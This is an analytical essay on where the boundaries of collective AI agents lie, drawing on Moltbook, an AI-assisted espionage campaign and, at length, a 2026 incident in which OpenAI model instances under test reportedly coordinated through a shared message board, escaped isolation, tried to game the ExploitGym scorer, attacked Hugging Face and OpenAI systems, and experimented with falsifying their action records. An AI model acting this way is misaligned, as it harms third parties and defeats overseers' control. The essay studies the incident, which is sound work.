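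An account's posts did not necessarily express its owner's intentions. Luo and colleagues compared accounts with their owners' posts on Twitter and found resemblances on 37 of 43 features, such as topics and emotional tone, but these were weak, with a typical correlation of about 0.07. The resemblances held even for accounts without a public description of their character. The accounts were also much more positive than their owners. Much of what appeared on Moltbook probably came from the models' tendencies rather than anybody's plan.

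### Where the parts of agency sit

An agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, and the ability to plan and act. A person has all of these, but in a group different components can supply them.

| | Espionage campaign | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | The operators chose the targets and knew the real purpose. The instances received tasks and a false purpose. | Owners' files and instructions supplied some, and the site's instructions others. |
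| **Situational awareness** | The instances examined the victims' systems. The operators knew who wanted the information. | The models read the forum and their memory files. Owners knew about events elsewhere, such as the price of a coin they were promoting. |
| **Planning** | The instances worked out most of the steps, and the operators approved the major ones. | The site's checklist set the routine. The models usually chose the words, though some owners may have dictated them. |
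| **Action** | The instances did nearly all of it, using software tools. | The accounts posted and commented, and sometimes a person did so through them. |

In the campaign, the operators supplied most of the goals, and the AI instances carried out most of the actions. Someone who looks only at who acted will leave out the operators, while looking only at who had the goal may lead them to treat the instances as tools. On Moltbook, each row contains several kinds of component, and the mixture differs between accounts.

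Lewis concludes that even the agent behind a single account has no bounded body, because the file that defines its character may be on the owner's hard drive while the model runs in a distant data centre. One task can involve several data centres, and the owner, the agent itself or an attacker can edit the file.

### Three rules for including people

**Include whoever supplies the goal.** This rule puts the operators inside the espionage unit, which seems right. It also includes a Moltbook owner who wrote a configuration file telling an account to promote a coin. But the rule can include people who are no longer involved. Suppose a woman's will says that her house should be sold to pay for a cat shelter. After she dies, her executor finds a buyer, and when that sale falls through, finds another. She supplied the goal, but she can't be part of the unit now pursuing it. An owner who wrote a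 file in January and then forgot about the account is in much the same position. The rule can also make an investigator include a long chain of people, since the spies' sponsors presumably gave them their goals, and somebody may have given the sponsors theirs.

**One possible rule is to include whoever can change the outcome.** This excludes the dead woman and includes the operators, who could have stopped the campaign at any of their decision points. But it would also include Anthropic, which stopped the attackers' use of Claude by banning their accounts, and it would be absurd to make Anthropic a member of the group it was trying to defeat. The rule does even worse on Moltbook, where it would include everyone on the internet. Wiz's researchers showed that they could edit a live post, and at that time anyone else could have done the same. An investigator could exclude Anthropic by including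 only people who use their influence to help the unit reach its goal, but would then have to know the goal before drawing the boundary, which invites gerrymandering.

**One rule includes anyone the system would replace or work around.** If a navigation team loses its plotter, somebody else takes over, which suggests that the plotter's role belongs to the team. The rule also includes the individual spies, because Claude's records allowed one operator to take over from another. But it would also count a night watchman as one of the burglars who work around him. The rule can also exclude the people who matter most. If a Moltbook owner who dictates every post loses interest, the account falls silent and nobody replaces the owner, so the rule leaves out the only person with a goal.

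A narrower rule avoids most of these counterexamples by including only people whose changes of mind the rest of the unit normally follows. It includes the spies, because the instances went to work on a new target when the spies chose one. It excludes the dead woman, who can't change her mind, the watchman, whose orders the burglars don't take, and Anthropic, which cut the campaign off without directing it. It includes an account's owner while they are still steering the account, but not after they abandon it.

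This rule suits Moltbook because it allows for degrees. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that accounts ignored the site's general advice to upvote good posts. After Moltbook added upvoting to the checklist as an explicit step, the share of comments that received upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The site's maintainers therefore had a lot of control over how often accounts posted but much less over what they upvoted.

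The narrower rule also has a counterexample. A taxi driver follows a passenger's changes of mind, but the passenger isn't part of the taxi company. The passenger might reasonably belong to the unit that makes one particular trip, so the investigator still has to specify the activity, as with the ship's cook. The investigator also needs evidence from an actual change of mind, or an experiment, to show that the others would follow. If AI instances stopped following their operator's new instructions, the operator would no longer be part of the unit, and the investigator would have to test whether the instances were pursuing a goal without the operator.

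## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, instances of OpenAI's models stopped following their instructions and began taking directions from one another. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an instance must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*. The instances were supposed to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They escaped their isolation, broke into computer systems at both companies and experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

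Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report. Both accounts call each instance an agent.

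### From one agent to tens of thousands

The first reports described something much smaller. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". Five days later, the headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) named a single model, though the article mentioned more than one. OpenAI (2026) announced that day that a combination of its models was responsible, but switched between "the models" and "the model" in describing what they did. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) then quoted a question about whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking, or whether its subagents' values had drifted from its own. The question assumes that one instance was in charge of the others.

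According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of instances that were meant to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those took part in the attack. Several became coordinators, but only after they had found the board.

METR counted an instance as an attacker if it did anything clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face passwords, so a stricter definition would give fewer than 700 attackers. If "tens of thousands" of instances means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board. A collective that included every instance in the test would therefore consist mostly of instances that had nothing to do with the incident.

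### How a search drew the boundary

OpenAI first gave METR about 80 transcripts, each recording one instance's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them after the fact by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they left out most of the attack. When METR sampled 15 messages about the attack, OpenAI could trace only 6 to authors whose transcripts were in this set.

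In mid-August, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts that partly overlapped with the first. It contained every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that matched a search for the board's location. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly. Selecting transcripts by this search was better because it brought in about 500 board users who hadn't attacked anyone. METR then picked 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99 of them among its transcripts.

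That check shows that METR had a nearly complete record of the board. It doesn't show that the board's users are the right unit, because the search and the check both started from the board. The search would match an instance that read the messages, disapproved and left, but might miss one that coordinated with others elsewhere. METR found instances exchanging files through other services, but thinks those services carried only a small share of the communication.

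The search also left METR without a comparison group of instances that had the same tasks but never found the board, because nearly all of its transcripts come from instances that did find it. This makes it hard to tell how much the board turned instances into attackers and how much it attracted instances that would have attacked something anyway.

### Eight candidate units

| Candidate unit | What it explains | What it misses |
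|---|---|---|
| One instance | Why it went looking for help, since its task seemed impossible and it kept trying | Where it got notes, passwords and assignments that it hadn't produced |
| Instances with the same task | Why some formed teams and handed over their research | Why instances with many different tasks worked together |
| A workstream, such as finding out how the scoring worked | Who did which job, and whose assignments they accepted | Why hundreds of instances dropped one workstream for another |
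| The 700 attackers | How the attack was divided up | The work that led to the attack, and the board users who stayed out of it |
| All 1,200 board users | How ideas and habits spread | The difference between taking part and just reading |
| The board users and the board | How work outlasted the instances that did it | Why so many instances were willing to use such a board |
| The model's weights | Why separate instances had the same ideas | Why instances of two models cooperated, and instances of one model disagreed |
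| OpenAI, with its staff and training | Where the tasks and the habit of collaborating came from | Why the attack happened although nobody at OpenAI wanted it |

Workstreams could lose members quickly, although their shared jobs may make them seem the most natural choice of unit. On 11 July, after one instance found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. An investigator who had chosen one of the earlier workstreams as the unit would have seen most of its members leave in a day.

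The causal-path rule works better with the activity "finding a way to pass the ExploitGym tasks" than with "attacking Hugging Face", which picks out members by the outcome. That makes the attackers the easiest group to gerrymander, though they are also the most tempting choice. The first activity includes the work on the board before the attack. It also includes the messages themselves, as stored records that affected what instances did next.

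Instances of the internal model were more likely to attack than instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers (roughly 665 instances) ran the internal model and about 5% (roughly 35) ran Sol. Compared with the search results, these figures suggest that about 62% of the internal model's instances on the board joined the attack, versus about 29% of Sol's. The comparison is rough, and the two groups may have had different tasks or different amounts of time, but it suggests that an instance's behavior depended on its weights as well as on what it read.

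It is harder to decide whether OpenAI's staff were part of the unit. They supplied the tasks and could change the outcome. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June on-call staff traced an alert to instances using an earlier message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Staff let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July after an outage, and shut down the active ExploitGym runs after another alert on 19 July. But the instances didn't follow the staff's instruction to use only the specified flaw. If the unit includes only people whose changes of mind the rest would normally follow, OpenAI's staff were mostly outside it.

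OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other instances, and later found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. Different rewards would probably have produced a model that behaved differently, so the training process might well count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test. That would help explain the instances' behaviour, but it would not make the attack OpenAI's goal.

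### Coordinators and followers

The first argument for calling the board's users one agent is a handover between two instances. The instance that founded the main board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a new instance with the same task arrived and said it had a much larger computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new instance became a leading coordinator. It gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. The instances that accepted them often delegated parts of the work.

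METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen instances had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The instances that received an assignment did not necessarily carry it out.

The bigger problem is that this coordinator didn't lead the attack. It had organised the search for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and it sent the attackers some assignments in case Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test. When the attackers found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing this. METR's analysis identified eleven main coordinators of the attack itself. So the best-documented chain of command mostly covers the work before the attack.

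There is more direct evidence that instances acted on one another's messages during the attack. One asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, and others decided to wait for its permission. Another instance had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The peer's message changed what the instance did, so the two didn't just happen to have the same idea.

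Peers could also restrain one another. One instance proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to object. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first instance dropped the idea. But this restraint often failed. One instance gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another complained that no one had answered its requests for a pause. OpenAI concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Few groups are perfectly coherent, so the confusion doesn't rule out a collective agent, but treating the board as a single planner would often lead to wrong predictions.

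### How much does 90% show?

METR reports that over 90% of 533 active instances quickly joined the attack. This figure may overstate how united the group was, because it covers only instances that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. It excludes any instance that looked at the board, disapproved and left within an hour. Of all 1,200 users, about 58% attacked. This understates willingness, because some instances had stopped running before the attack and others arrived after it. Some of those that joined may also have taken part only briefly.

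A high rate of joining doesn't require a shared plan either. When a newspaper reports gold in a river, thousands of prospectors may set off the same week, each hoping to get rich. Similarly, many instances on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they hoped to find information on Hugging Face that would help them pass. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Each of these tasks was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

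Unlike prospectors, who usually keep a good find to themselves, these instances posted theirs for everyone. METR looked for free-riding, in which instances use others' discoveries while working only on their own tasks, and didn't notice any. Sharing had little downside, since one instance's success didn't reduce another's chances, and OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate. The sharing is therefore some evidence of a cooperative group, but weaker evidence than it would be among competing people.

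Instances with the same weights can also agree without any contact, as correlated copies can when they answer the same question. The board's mailboxes are an unusually clear example. On 9 July, one instance created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, after the board became cluttered, a second instance had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first folder. About eight hours after that, a third instance set up a mailbox, and within minutes another instance found it and explicitly copied the idea.

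An investigator who saw only the folders might have concluded that a single custom was spreading from the start. METR had the instances' written reasoning, so it could tell when they were inventing the custom themselves and when they were copying it. But the instances' similarity may also have helped them communicate. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

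METR warns that the instances of GPT-5.6 Sol it used to read most of the transcripts may have exaggerated how coordinated the activity was. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on these instances, and it found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the instance they were reading about. If all instances with the same weights count as one unit, the instances reading the transcripts were themselves part of one of the units under investigation.

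### Giving up a task for the group

Some instances took risks that are hard to explain by self-interest. An instance stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from what happens next. To let other instances learn from it, an instance would arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board after its own run had ended, even though a mistake might make it fail its task. The group learned part of the command that ran the scorer this way. Other instances volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make their own tasks impossible if they failed.

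METR believes even a very long-lived instance of similar ability couldn't have reached some of these results alone. This is nearly true by definition for the experiments that needed one instance to stop and another to carry on. But by 13 July, the group still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

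A lone instance could even have done better than the group. Within hours, the board's users had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent days on this problem, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check transcripts, so an instance that submitted the flag would have passed.

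The sacrifices are also less generous than they first appear, because the instances had little to give up. Recruiters looked for instances that had little computing budget left, or that believed the scorer would already fail them because the flag appeared in their records. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that it had nothing to lose and could "save hundreds". Another instance still had a very large budget, but went ahead after deciding that "our own utility maybe already near zero".

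This altruism had limits. When its own turn came, the instance that first proposed reporting on the scorer estimated that the most ambitious version of its plan had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its task and would help in fewer than 5% of cases. It removed the reporting program minutes before submitting its answer. Others were more willing to help. One noted that its experiment would benefit only its peers, and ran it anyway. Instances gave some weight to the group, but often much less than they gave to their own tasks.

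### Was the goal only the assigned one?

OpenAI said in its July announcement that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and went to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal". If this is right, the attack can be explained without a collective goal, because each instance was trying to pass its own task and attacking Hugging Face seemed like a way to do it.

METR's analysis of 100 instances that joined during the busiest hour mostly supports this view. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. An instance could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

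By August, OpenAI had also found that some instances had stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks and begun to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. One observed that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". METR likewise found that instances often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. The assigned goal seems to explain why most instances joined, but less of what some of them did afterwards.

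OpenAI could have tested these explanations by posting convincing proof on the board that the scorer would accept any correct flag. Instances whose only goal was to pass would have submitted their answers, and the attack would have faded quickly. If the group had acquired a goal of its own, such as gaining access to more computers, some instances would have continued the attack. OpenAI could also have given the proof to just one instance to see whether it submitted its answer at once or told the others first.

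METR could not try anything like this with the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The only remaining evidence is a record of what happened, which fits both a large number of similar instances cooperating for their own ends and a loose group that was beginning to have shared ends.

### A collective that changed its members

The board's users also changed from day to day. Instances arrived in batches as OpenAI started new runs, and left when they submitted an answer or ran out of budget. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. All eleven main attack coordinators were gone by early that day.

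This accidentally tested whether the group could survive without its leaders. The attack lost momentum, but so many ordinary participants had disappeared too that their loss could explain the decline. The instances had also failed to find what they were looking for. Posts continued on the board, though, and on 13 July another instance was coordinating what was left of the attack and an effort to break into OpenAI's own systems. Like the ship's navigation team, the group could fill a vacant role, at least on a smaller scale.

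An earlier board shows a different kind of continuity, in which communication resumed after the messages were erased. On 12 May, during training, an instance left a note asking whether any other instance had a file it needed. Others found the note and started leaving their own. On 6 July, while repairing damage from an outage, OpenAI replaced the service the instances were using and erased the messages without realising their significance. New test runs began late on 7 July, and within about 20 hours instances were communicating again.

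The founder of the main July board didn't know that another group had started a board about five hours earlier, and it had no notes from the May and June instances. The link between the two periods was the internal model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use.

On 19 July, in a separate test, instances of a different internal model found files that earlier instances had left behind and used them to regain access to OpenAI's systems. The later instances had the earlier group's records but ran on different weights.

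| | Same weights as the July attackers? | Access to their records? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model's instances before the wipe | Largely | No |
| The successor to the board's founder | Yes | Yes |
| The other model's instances on 19 July | No | Yes |

Grouping instances by shared weights includes those of May and June but leaves out those of 19 July, while grouping them by shared records does the reverse. Neither criterion seems quite right, because instances can have the same weights without working together, and one can use records that another left behind without becoming its accomplice. There is a stronger case for counting the founder and its successor as a collective, because they discussed their work and the successor knowingly took over from the founder.

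Both kinds of continuity matter for preventing another attack, though. Erasing the board removed the group's knowledge but not the tendency to build a board, and withdrawing the model would have left the files that a different model later used.

Even a single instance can lose track of its own past. The instances' virtual computers sometimes reset, which wiped their recent memory but left their messages on the board. METR found one instance that came across messages it didn't remember sending.

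The official dates of the incident are another boundary in time. OpenAI set METR's investigation period to end on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. This makes sense for a study of the attack, but it makes the unit seem to end when the attack did. Instances kept using the board after that date, and some later arrivals copied the first group's habits.

### Names and signatures

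The instances also drew boundaries of their own. Most took names, often from their tasks, and used them to address messages and claim jobs. The founder's successor picked a name to distinguish itself from the founder. Instances working together also named "owners", who had the right to change a shared file. In one case, an owner went quiet after its file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put back a copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

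Anyone could post under any name. Early on 13 July, one instance admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. Soon afterwards, an instance began signing its messages cryptographically. It published a key that anyone could use to check its signatures and kept secret the matching key for making them. METR counted 19 named identities with public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

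A signature shows that whoever wrote a message also controls the key behind the earlier ones. It doesn't show who originally published the key, and at least one instance appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. Still, a boundary based on signatures doesn't depend on an observer's judgment. METR could test each signature mathematically, whereas it had been unsure at first whether a name on the board always referred to the same instance.

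But a group agent would need a way to tell members from outsiders, and the signatures only distinguished one member from another. An ant colony keeps strangers out, whereas any instance that found the board could read it and post, and there was no membership list. The signatures did help instances decide whose orders to trust, since some instances used them mainly for important instructions to go ahead or wait. That could have been a first step towards the kind of authorised voice that Pettit looks for in a group agent, although the board had no single spokesperson.

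The instances' choice of words is a worse guide. Their references to a "swarm" and a "collective" are weak evidence that they saw themselves as one group, because they also used "we" for a single instance. The instance that gave up its large budget wrote "our chance" about its own task and "team" about the others.

The signatures are limited evidence about the attack because the first ones appeared on 13 July, two days after the main break-in and a day after most of the coordinators had stopped running. An investigator who used the published keys as a membership list would have 19 names and miss nearly all of the roughly 700 instances that attacked Hugging Face.
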